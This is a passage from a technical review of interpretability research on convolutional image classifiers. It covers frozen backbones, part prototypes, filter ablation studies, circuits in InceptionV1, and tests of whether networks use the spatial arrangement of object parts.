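The drawback of freezing is that the network may not have the filters one wants. If its filters respond the same way to a horse's ear and a tuft of mane, no graph can separate the two by appearance, though it may still separate them by position. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found good detectors for only 34 of 105 parts, even after searching for combinations of filters. In the table above, the part loss raised the average consistency score of VGG-16 trained on one animal from 0.495 to 0.770, which suggests how much the filters could improve.

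*Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) tested the effect of freezing more directly, using a network that classifies geospatial images by comparing them with learned examples. The network scored 0.870 with its pre-trained layers frozen and 0.917 when training could change them.

### Fine-tuned first, frozen later

The And-Or and explanatory graphs describe a frozen VGG-16, but Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it separately for each kind of animal, using crops of that animal as positive examples and other images as negative ones. The graph for a sheep's head therefore describes a network fine-tuned only to classify whether a picture shows a sheep.

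Fine-tuning the network before freezing it had already removed some of what freezing is supposed to protect. The fine-tuned network can't classify images into ImageNet's other categories, and its graph can't be used to explain why the original VGG-16 classified a picture as a ram rather than an ibex. The graphs for sheep and cows also come from different networks, so a filter with the same number in both started with the same weights but may have changed in different ways.

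Fine-tuning could have strengthened or weakened the part responses. Further training on sheep may sharpen the network's head filters. But wool alone might be enough to tell sheep from most other images, so training on the new task may do less to preserve a detailed response to heads.

The best available evidence suggests that most part responses come from ImageNet training. In tests by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, fine-tuning raised VGG-16's mean average precision for parts by only four points. But they fine-tuned it to detect 20 kinds of object, which is a different task from separating one animal from everything else. Building the same And-Or graph on the original VGG-16 would show more directly how much the fine-tuning contributed.

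Fine-tuning isn't a necessary step, as the work of Fong and Vedaldi and of Wang and colleagues on unchanged ImageNet networks shows.

### Part prototypes on a frozen backbone

Recent work often explains images through *part prototypes*, examples of image parts that a network compares with a new picture. An explanation might match a bird's wing to wings in five training photographs. ProtoPNet, which introduced the approach in 2019, learns its prototypes while training the *backbone*, the layers that produce the final feature maps. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to tell whether a good result comes from the prototypes or from changes to the backbone.

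Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, add prototypes without changing the network's answers. Their method applies to classifiers that average each final feature map to one number and then compute the category scores from these averages with a single matrix of weights, $A$. At every position, EPIC multiplies the vector of activations $z$ by an invertible matrix $U$, which gives new channels that are each a weighted sum of the original feature maps. It then replaces $A$ with $AU^{-1}$. Averaging and matrix multiplication can be done in either order, so

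$$AU^{-1}\,\text{mean}(Uz)=A\,\text{mean}(z),$$

and every category score stays the same. Bau and colleagues had relied on the same fact when they rotated AlexNet's filters to make them *less* readable. EPIC searches for a $U$ that makes them more readable.

For each new channel, the program finds the training photographs that activate it most and, in each, the position of the highest activation. If $p$ is the vector of all the new channels at that position, the *purity* of channel $k$ is

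$$\frac{p_k}{\lVert p\rVert}.$$

A purity of 1 means that no other channel is active there. Training changes $U$ solely to raise the purity, while the backbone and $A$ stay frozen. It runs for 20 rounds and selects the photographs again every two rounds, starting with 100 per channel and ending with the five that become the channel's prototypes.

For example, suppose a network has two filters with activations of (3, 4) at a bird's wing, and its weights for "jay" are (1, 2). The wing adds 3 + 8 = 11 to the score before averaging. The purity of the second channel is 4/5 = 0.8. The rotation

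$$U=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

turns the activations into (0, 5), so the purity becomes 1. The weights become (−0.4, 2.2), and the contribution is still 5 × 2.2 = 11. But now it all comes from one channel, which the program can illustrate with five photographs of wings.

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 final feature maps, so $U$ contains about 4.2 million numbers, and training on ImageNet took up to 16 hours on one graphics card for the larger networks. The method can't explain VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers after its convolutional ones.

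Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), in *InfoDisent*, had earlier used a similar matrix on a frozen backbone. They also trained a new classification layer with only non-negative weights, so the classifier as a whole was not frozen. In addition, they replaced the average of each channel with the difference between its strongest positive and strongest negative responses. Borycki and colleagues report the following accuracies on ImageNet.

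| Network | Original | EPIC | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 66.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.4% | 84.4% | 82.8% |

InfoDisent sometimes classified birds more accurately than the original network (78.3% against 76.0% for ResNet-34). Its explanations are therefore about its own answers, which can differ from those of the original network.

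Several newer methods make the same compromise. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) freezes the backbone and learns a codebook of typical activation vectors, usually about ten times as many as there are categories. It then trains a new classification layer on how well the image matches each vector. With ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.5% on birds but rose from 92.8% to 95.4% on flowers. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) finds its prototypes with k-means and replaces the original classifier with one based on the nearest prototype. *ProDG* (2026) learns a matrix for a frozen backbone, as EPIC does, but illustrates the channels with generated images instead of training photographs.

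Janusz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an image affect the result. With a ConvNeXt backbone, ProtoQuant's accuracy fell by 1.7 points, compared with 4.8 to 8.2 for four older prototype networks. They attribute the smaller drop to the frozen backbone and the codebook. But ProtoQuant started from a much more accurate network (87.9%, against 76.4% to 81.6%), which may already have been less sensitive to such changes.

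A method can keep the network's answers intact without giving helpful explanations. Borycki and colleagues showed people explanations for a network's two highest-scoring categories and asked which one the network had chosen. People who saw EPIC's explanations were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on birds, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate study, the figures for InfoDisent were 59.3% and 64.7%. In another test, people who saw EPIC's explanations recognized only 29.4% of the network's mistakes on birds.

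High purity means that one channel dominates at the strongest responses, whether they fall on a wing, a patch of blue or a texture, so it doesn't make a channel a part detector either. Borycki and colleagues list colours and textures among the concepts that EPIC finds. The five photographs for each channel can't settle whether it detects a part, because they show only its strongest responses.

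## Whether part filters drive the classification

The And-Or graph on VGG-16 can locate a sheep's head correctly without showing why the network classifies the image as a sheep. It uses only the convolutional layers, not the three fully connected layers that produce the classification. In the standard VGG-16, the last 512 feature maps are pooled to 7 by 7, and the resulting 25,088 numbers pass through fully connected layers with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs. These three layers hold about 124 million of the network's 138 million weights.

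The fully connected layers determine how each response affects the class scores. The first of these layers has a separate weight for every position in every feature map, so a response to a head near the top left of the photograph can raise the score for "sheep", while the same response near the bottom right has no effect or lowers it.

### Evidence that would close the gap

The most direct test is to change the units and see whether the network's output changes. Units are *necessary* to the extent that switching them off lowers the score for a class such as "sheep", and *sufficient* to the extent that the network still outputs "sheep" when only those units are left on, or starts to output it when they are turned up.

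Either test needs a control, because switching off any active units disturbs the layers above. A parse graph selects one unit for each of a template's roughly 4,600 patterns. One could ablate those units, record how far the score falls, and then repeat the test with the same number of equally active units from the same layers, elsewhere on the sheep. If the score falls equally far both times, the graph has located the head, but the classifier doesn't depend on the selected units more than on the others.

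*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a stricter control on a different kind of vision network. It compares each ablation with a disturbance of the same size and position that is unrelated to what the removed block computed, so any extra damage from the ablation must come from losing that computation.

Most experiments on convolutional networks remove whole filters instead of selected units. If a filter responds to both heads and tails, removing it deletes both responses. A drop in the score shows that the network uses the filter, but not that it uses the response to the head. One would test that by zeroing only the part of the filter's feature map that lies over the head.

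### Class-selective filters and average performance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the filters that look most meaningful are also the ones that matter most. They defined a filter's *class selectivity* as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the filter's mean activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean for all other classes. A filter with a mean of 6 for sheep and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5. The measure is 0 if every class activates the filter equally and 1 if only one class activates it at all.

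They then set the whole feature map of one filter at a time to zero and measured the increase in the network's error on test images. The convolutional networks were an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. In both, removing selective filters raised the error no more than removing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 network, selectivity and importance were negatively correlated (−0.428), almost entirely because of the early layers. The later layers showed no relationship.

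Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor guide to a filter's importance, and that studying highly selective filters might be misleading. They also suggested that such filters could harm the network. However, they tested selectivity for classes and note that the result may not apply to selectivity for features. This matters for parts because a filter that responds equally to the heads of all six PASCAL animals has zero class selectivity among those animals, however well it detects heads.

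How important a filter appears can also depend on how one switches it off. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a filter at its average activation hurt the network's performance more than setting it to zero.

### Accuracy class by class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but looked at each class separately. They trained AlexNet and an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then removed one filter at a time.

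One filter in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

The overall figure hides this damage because it is an average. With equal numbers of test photographs per class,

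$$\Delta A=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta A_k,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\Delta A_k$ is the change in accuracy for class $k$. A loss of 50 points in one class out of 365 changes the average by only 0.14 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel even that.

Average accuracy also gives more weight to filters that contribute to many classes. Suppose a network has 100 classes. Removing filter A lowers accuracy by 40 points in one class, so the average falls by 0.4 points. Removing filter B lowers accuracy by two points in each of 50 classes, so the average falls by 1 point. Filter B looks more important overall, although A matters far more to its own class. Zhou and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. In Zhou and colleagues' networks too, removing selective filters reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced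 accuracy more in the worst-affected class.

For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet, removing just that filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points. The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some drop, even if the changes are random, so this figure needs a comparison. Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations into random mixtures of filters, as in Network Dissection, and removed one mixture at a time. The worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy than when they removed a real filter, so class-specific damage is partly a property of individual filters.

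They also removed filters in groups, choosing at each step the filter whose removal most reduced performance on a given class. Removing five filters this way reduced performance on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40. Removing the same number of filters at random had almost no effect.

Few of these examples concern parts of objects. The closest is a filter in the ImageNet AlexNet that responds to wheels. Wheels are an important part of all three classes worst affected by its removal. There is also some evidence that a filter's label predicts its effect. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be worst affected by removing a filter, based on how well the filter matched each of Network Dissection's concepts. On filters from networks it had not seen, the classifier picked the right class from 365 options 38.7%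 of the time.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some filters are important to most classes, some to particular classes, and some to none. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' ablations give more direct evidence about parts, because the researchers checked how many of the important filters responded to a part.

### Twenty filters for a ski resort

In their 2020 study of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, Bau and colleagues tested how much a class's accuracy depends on a small group of filters. For each class, they ranked the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training photographs. They then removed groups of filters and tested the network on new photographs, so a filter that had looked important only by chance gained no advantage in the test.

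They measured how well the network told ski resorts from all other scenes, with both groups weighted equally, so that guessing gives 50%.

| Filters removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four filters most important for recognizing ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without the top 20, the network can hardly recognize a ski resort, but it classifies scenes in general almost as well as before. With only those 20, it still separates ski resorts from other scenes fairly well but loses nearly all its ability to classify other scenes. The 20 filters are therefore close to necessary and sufficient for recognizing ski resorts. The same pattern holds across all 365 classes. On average, removing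 a class's top 20 filters reduces accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowers it by only 3.6 points.

This is strong evidence that a trained network relies on particular filters for particular answers, but weaker evidence about what those filters contribute. Bau and colleagues ranked the filters by their effect on the class, not by their labels, so a group of 20 can include filters with no clear meaning. Snow and trees are also objects and materials in a scene rather than parts of an object. A network that classifies animals may depend on filters for heads and legs in the same way, or it may depend on filters for fur.

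Bau and colleagues also found that the filters with the clearest labels tended to be important to many classes. This fits the example of a head filter shared by six animals, so neither class selectivity nor the effect on a single class fully measures a part's importance.

### When other filters carry the same evidence

A filter can contribute to an answer even if removing it doesn't change that answer. Suppose one filter responds to a sheep's face and another to its ears, and each adds 4 to the score for "sheep", for a total of 8. The score for "goat" is 3. If either filter is removed, "sheep" still has the higher score, 4 to 3.

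| Filters left on | Sheep | Goat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 3 | Sheep |
| Face only | 4 | 3 | Sheep |
| Ears only | 4 | 3 | Sheep |
| Neither | 0 | 3 | Goat |

Suppose two filters each supply half of the score for a class, and either half is enough to keep the network's answer the same. Removing one filter at a time lowers the score without changing the answer, so checking only the answer would miss both contributions. Removing both filters changes the answer. Measuring the score can also miss a contribution if a later unit has already reached its limit. For example, if each filter's response is at least 4 and a later unit adds the two responses but never passes on more than 4, removing either filter leaves that unit's output unchanged.

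Pooling has a similar effect within one feature map, because it keeps only the largest activation in each small square. If someone switches off a unit with an activation of 5, a neighbour with 4 takes its place. The test of the parse graph above would remove scattered single units, so a small drop might mean only that their neighbours responded to the same head. The test would therefore also need to switch off whole patches.

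The network's weights are frozen, so it doesn't adapt when a filter is removed. The other filters in the same layer respond exactly as before, but their evidence is enough for the classification only if the later weights already use it. *Shannon observables* (2025) points out that other filters may still carry the removed filter's information while the frozen weights have no way to use it. A large drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the removed filter was the only one with that information.

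How much the filters overlap, and so how much any one of them matters, depends partly on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with a random half of the filters in the last convolutional layer turned off at each step. Removing any one of those filters after training did much less damage to individual classes, but removing filters from the layer before it did more. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, also reduced the network's dependence on single filters.

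Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, separate two properties that a single ablation combines. One is how much a filter's activation reveals about whether the network will choose the right class. The other is how easily the rest of the layer can take over from it. For the second, they measure a filter's overlap with the $N-1$ others in its layer,

$$\bar R_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_{ij}^2)\Big],$$

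where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between filters $i$ and $j$. A correlation of 0.9 adds 0.83 to the sum and one of 0.3 adds only 0.05, so the score mainly reflects close duplicates.

They applied these measures to VGG-16, an 18-layer residual network and MobileNetV2, all trained on 100 classes of small photographs. When they grouped filters by how strongly they responded to variation in the input and how much they overlapped, the groups had almost nothing in common with groups based on information about the task. Their agreement was 0.02 on a scale where chance gives 0 and identical groups give 1. The first kind of measure was also a better guide to which filters one could remove. So a filter can be informative about the class and still be easy to do without. (The size of a filter's weights, a much simpler measure, remained the best single guide for VGG-16.)

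Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from the results that networks don't need to learn selective filters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that ablating a trained network can't show this, because ablation reveals only what that network uses. However, explaining a frozen network requires knowing what it uses, and it may depend on its head detector even if it could have learned to classify without one.

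### Interventions from 2026

Newer experiments support the class-by-class results but also show that activation is an unreliable guide to which filters matter. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a small convolutional network with 224 filters, trained on CIFAR-10. For each class, they took test photographs that the network classified correctly and switched off the eight filters most selective for that class. Accuracy fell from 100% to 61.7%, whereas switching off eight random filters lowered it by only 3.6 points. The gap between selected and random filters grew from 11.2 points with three filters to 34.7 with eight, which suggests that the network's answer depends on a group of filters. Deer were an exception, with a gap of only 4.7 points.

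The random filters are a weak control because they matched the selected ones in number but not necessarily in activation. A filter that mostly responds to ships may be nearly inactive on a photograph of a dog, so switching it off would change little. A better control would be filters that are equally active on dogs but less selective for them.

Chouman and colleagues also tested whether part filters are sufficient to change the classification. Amplifying the eight filters for another class changed the network's answer to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. But they multiplied the activations by 30 to 70, far beyond what an ordinary photograph would produce. The test shows that the filters can push the network towards a class, and gives little evidence of how much they normally do so.

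Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured each filter's contribution to the answer as well as its activation. The simplest measure of contribution is activation multiplied by gradient, which Zhang and colleagues used in a later experiment with the explanatory graph. If a unit's activation is 10 and its gradient is −0.3, meaning that a small increase in activation lowers the score by 0.3 times that increase, its contribution is −3. A strongly active unit can therefore count against the answer. For their main results, Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients, a related method that averages the gradient over a range of inputs, and summed the contributions over each feature map.

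Melander and colleagues then trained one sparse autoencoder on the contributions of filters in a 50-layer residual network and another on their activations. Each autoencoder produced groups of filters that tend to act together. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they found the group most closely associated with the class and removed its top filters. They could eliminate correct answers for the class by removing fewer filters when the groups were based on contributions. Those groups also preserved correct answers better when they kept only the selected filters.

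The contributions should have some advantage, since they already take the network's output into account. But the result is directly relevant to the And-Or and explanatory graphs, which select their patterns from activations and positions alone. The strongest and most consistent responses to a head may not be the ones that raise the score for "sheep". Melander and colleagues' groups aren't necessarily part detectors, since their examples for "violin" include hands as well as shiny wood.

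Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, reconstructed images from single late filters of several ImageNet networks and found that each reconstruction kept much of the whole scene. Summing all the filters that favour a class also kept both animal and background, as did summing all those that count against it. The image concentrated on the animal only when Shu combined the two sums. If these reconstructions reflect what the classifier uses, its answer depends on many filters cancelling each other out, and no single filter would explain it. This evidence is indirect because the reconstructions come from a separate procedure with its own trained corrections.

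### A car detector read from the weights

Ablation shows that a filter matters, but not how the network builds it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) instead examined the weights between layers of InceptionV1. They called a group of filters and the weights connecting them a *circuit*.

One filter in a middle layer called mixed4c responds to cars. Among the filters that feed into it, some respond to car windows and others to wheels. Each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The grid for windows has its positive weights at the top, and the grid for wheels has them at the bottom. The car filter therefore responds most when there are windows above and wheels below. (A set of reading notes with nearly the same title, *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, lists the car's body as a third input.)

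This is a hierarchy of parts, like those in And-Or graphs, but it consists of the network's own weights. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it differs from a hierarchy based on responses that occur together. In this example, three earlier filters are active in every photograph of a car.

| Earlier filter | Where it responds | Activation | Weight above centre | Weight below centre |
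|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Above | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Wheel | Below | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Road | Below | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The car filter's total is 3 × 2 + 4 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 14. Without the wheel filter it falls to 6, and without the road filter it stays at 14. The road filter is the most active of the three and always responds in the same place relative to the car. A method based on steady relative positions, such as the explanatory graph, could therefore link "road" to "car" as readily as it links "wheel" to "car", even though the road filter has a weight of 0 and so does not affect the car filter.

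Some of the explanatory graph's links also skip a layer. They connect the tenth convolutional layer of VGG-16 to the twelfth, so no single set of weights corresponds to them.

Olah and colleagues found an even closer parallel to an And-Or graph in InceptionV1's filters for dogs' heads. Over several layers, the network has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway suppresses the other. Later filters respond to heads facing either way, so they act like an OR node with two templates, although nobody designed them to do so.

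Reading weights also has limits. In InceptionV1, many connections between two layers pass through an extra small layer. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights on either side of it together, which ignores a step that replaces negative values with zero. They also acknowledge that many smaller weights remain unexplained. Most importantly, the meaning of a weight depends on the filters at either end. If the "wheel" filter also responds to round tables, the weight from it doesn't connect only wheels to cars. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, therefore puts understanding the filters before understanding the weights between them.

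The account of the car circuit also stops at a filter in the middle of the network. It explains how that filter comes to respond to cars, but not how much the scores for "sports car" or "minivan" depend on it. Olah and colleagues say that a circuit's predictions can be tested by editing weights. Here, one could set the wheel weights to zero, check that the car filter responds less, and then measure the scores for each kind of car. Olah and colleagues don't report this test for the car circuit. For an earlier circuit, which detects curves, they set all the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the result largely reproduced the original filters' behaviour.

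### Cars spread over dog filters

In the next layer, Olah and colleagues expected to find another car filter. Instead, the network spread its response to cars over several filters that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They call this *superposition* and suggest that it lets the network represent more things with fewer filters. Since cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can usually distinguish them by the combination of active filters.

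Ablation results and labels are harder to interpret when a network spreads its evidence for cars across filters that also respond to other objects. If someone removes a "dog" filter and accuracy falls for minivans, the drop looks like an accident unless one knows that the filter also carries part of the evidence for cars. A label based on the filter's strongest responses would not show this. The wheels, windows and car also would not form a simple chain in a graph whose nodes each belong to one filter, because no single node would follow the wheels and windows.

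Weights are also harder to interpret when a filter responds to several different things. Another filter in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected filters have five meanings each, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

Later researchers have used sparse autoencoders to separate these meanings. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) split some mixed filters in the early layers into clearer features and found curve detectors that were not visible in any single filter. Bozoukov did similar work in the later layers, where the car circuit is, and reported examples of features spread across layers as well as across filters.

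Even with clearer features, the connections between them still need to be tested. Žukowska et al. (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, say that earlier methods for vision networks identify important filters or features but don't model the connections between them. They test connections directly, though in vision transformers. They remove the object from a photograph, fill in the gap, and run the network on the altered picture. Then they restore the original signal only along the connections in a proposed circuit. If the network makes its original prediction again, those connections are sufficient to produce it. The equivalent test in InceptionV1 would be to paint a car out of a photograph, restore only the signals that run from the window and wheel filters through the car filter to the output, and check whether the network predicts "minivan" again.

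## Whether the network uses the arrangement of parts

The car filter in InceptionV1 responds most when windows lie above wheels, so the arrangement of parts affects at least one filter in the middle of that network. This does not show that the arrangement affects the final classification. The And-Or and explanatory graphs score a photograph higher when its patterns keep their usual offsets. If these offsets do not affect the classifier's output, the graphs describe how an object's parts are arranged, not how the network recognizes the object.

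A network could use the arrangement of parts at more than one stage. A late filter with a large receptive field might respond only to an ear beside a muzzle. The layers after the last convolution might also use position, as VGG-16's fully connected layers can. ResNet-50 averages each final feature map to one number before it classifies, so any arrangement it uses must already have affected the activations in those maps.

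### A face with its parts moved

In this invented example, a face has three parts in a column, and someone edits a photograph to swap the eyes and the mouth. Rows are numbered from the top.

| Part | Response | Row in the ordinary face | Row in the edited face | Centre estimated from the edited face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Nose | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mouth | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

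In the ordinary face, every part's offset puts the face's centre at row 2, so a simple part graph gives the face the sum of the responses, 12. In the edited face, the estimates of the centre differ. Row 2 is still the best compromise, but the squared distances from it add up to 2² + 0² + 2² = 8, which lowers the score to 4. (With the graph on VGG-16, the score might drop further, because the moved mouth could fall outside the graph's search square.) A position-blind classifier adds up the same three responses wherever they occur, so it gives both faces 12.

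Suppose one runs a real network on both pictures. If its score for "face" hardly changes, the network doesn't need this arrangement to recognize a face, and the graph has added the offsets. If the score falls sharply, the arrangement may matter, but the editing might also have damaged the eyes or created misleading edges. Cutting out the parts and pasting them back where they were would test for that. In VGG-16, the score could also fall because of where each part sits in the picture rather than how the parts relate to each other. Shifting the whole face would test for this. A moderate fall would suggest that the network uses the arrangement along with other evidence.

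### Evidence from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a classifier that can't use the arrangement of distant parts. The classifier is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters, which keeps the receptive fields in the last layer small. It is called a BagNet, after older "bag-of-features" methods that counted image fragments and ignored their arrangement. The largest version uses patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of a 224 by 224 photograph.

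For each patch $p$, the network computes a list of 2,048 numbers, $f(p)$, and multiplies it by a set of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$. The score for the class is the average over all $N$ patches:

$$S_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_p w_c\cdot f(p).$$

The formula doesn't include the patch's position, so shuffling the patches would leave the score unchanged. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of only five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. Arrangement still matters within a patch, so a BagNet can distinguish an eye from a jumble of the same pixels.

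A BagNet using 33-pixel patches ranked the correct class in its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. A network therefore gains very little accuracy on ImageNet by learning how distant parts fit together. But VGG-16 is a different network, and it might use the arrangement of parts even though it could do nearly as well without it.

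Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis program, which generates a new image that keeps the statistics of a network's hidden activations but not their layout, so fragments of the object survive in different places. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on the scrambled images, while people find many of them much harder to recognize than the originals. This kind of texture synthesis doesn't work for residual networks, so the result applies only to VGG.

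A second test checked for interactions between parts. If a network compares the position of a muzzle with that of an ear, covering the muzzle should usually change how much the ear matters. In a BagNet, covering several well-separated patches at once lowers the score by exactly the sum of the drops from covering each one alone. VGG-16 gave similar results for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, although deeper networks showed more interaction. Many offsets in a part graph are much longer than 30 pixels. For example, the ear and muzzle of an animal that fills the picture can easily be 60 pixels apart.

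### Scrambled silhouettes and a cat with elephant skin

The closest published experiment to the edited face is in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* by Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018). They rearranged the parts of six black silhouettes (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) while keeping most of the local edges. VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, had classified all six correctly when they were intact. After the rearrangement, the correct label stayed among the network's top five for all but the shirt, for which it still output "sweatshirt". Given one second to look, people identified 23% of the scrambled silhouettes and 97% of the intact ones.

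When Baker and colleagues instead kept the overall shape but gave the outline jagged edges, the network failed and people had no difficulty. Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks have access to local shape but not to global shape. Six pictures are too few to support the claim about global shape. The probability of the correct label was also 2.26 times higher on average for the intact silhouettes, so the arrangement had some effect even when the network still chose the correct label.

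Another experiment by Baker and colleagues compared man-made objects with animals, the only objects in Zhang and colleagues' part tests. They filled 40 silhouettes, each with the surface of a different object, such as a camel's outline with zebra stripes. VGG-19 scored the shape's label higher than the surface's on 14 of 20 man-made objects but only 3 of 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that an animal's outline changes too much with its pose to be a reliable clue, or that man-made objects have more distinctive local features, such as the hook of a hammer.

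In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, to make 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its shape choices to 81%. The repainting makes texture useless as a clue. The table gives top-five accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of picture.

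| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The widening gap suggests that ResNet-50 can learn to combine evidence over long distances when small patches are no longer enough. Its limited use of shape after ordinary training is therefore not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

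However, a network could choose shape over texture without using the arrangement of parts. It could answer "cat" because the picture contains two pointed ears, without registering where they are. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) calls processing *configural* when the exact arrangement of parts affects how an object looks or what it is taken to be. The offsets in a part graph are configural information, and the elephant-skinned cat doesn't separately test whether a network uses such information.

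### Suppressing one kind of feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the repainted pictures favour texture, because it covers the background as well as the object and often includes pieces of outline. They also argue that these pictures show which clue a network follows when two disagree, whereas a network relies on a clue if it does worse without it.

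They therefore took 800 photographs from 16 categories and weakened one kind of information at a time. They disturbed shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the tiles, and reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each network kept, with people for comparison.

| | Tiles shuffled, 3 × 3 | Tiles shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
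|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce the dependence.

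The 3 by 3 column is more useful for studying the arrangement of parts. Its tiles are about 75 pixels wide, enough for a whole head in many photographs, so shuffling them separates head from body and body from legs. ResNet-50 with basic training still kept 83% of its accuracy. The large losses in the 6 by 6 column are harder to interpret because tiles 37 pixels wide cut through the parts. Only about 3% of the 33-pixel patches that fit into a photograph lie entirely within one of these tiles, compared with 44% for the larger tiles. The finer shuffle would therefore alter nearly every patch that a BagNet uses, and could badly hurt even a classifier that ignores arrangement by design.

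Neither grid tests the offsets between parts of a head very well. The larger tiles often leave the eyes, ears and muzzle in place, and the smaller ones may cut through them. Burgert and colleagues also say that shuffling adds artificial block edges and that some training methods resemble the tests. This resemblance could explain part of the improvement in the newer networks.

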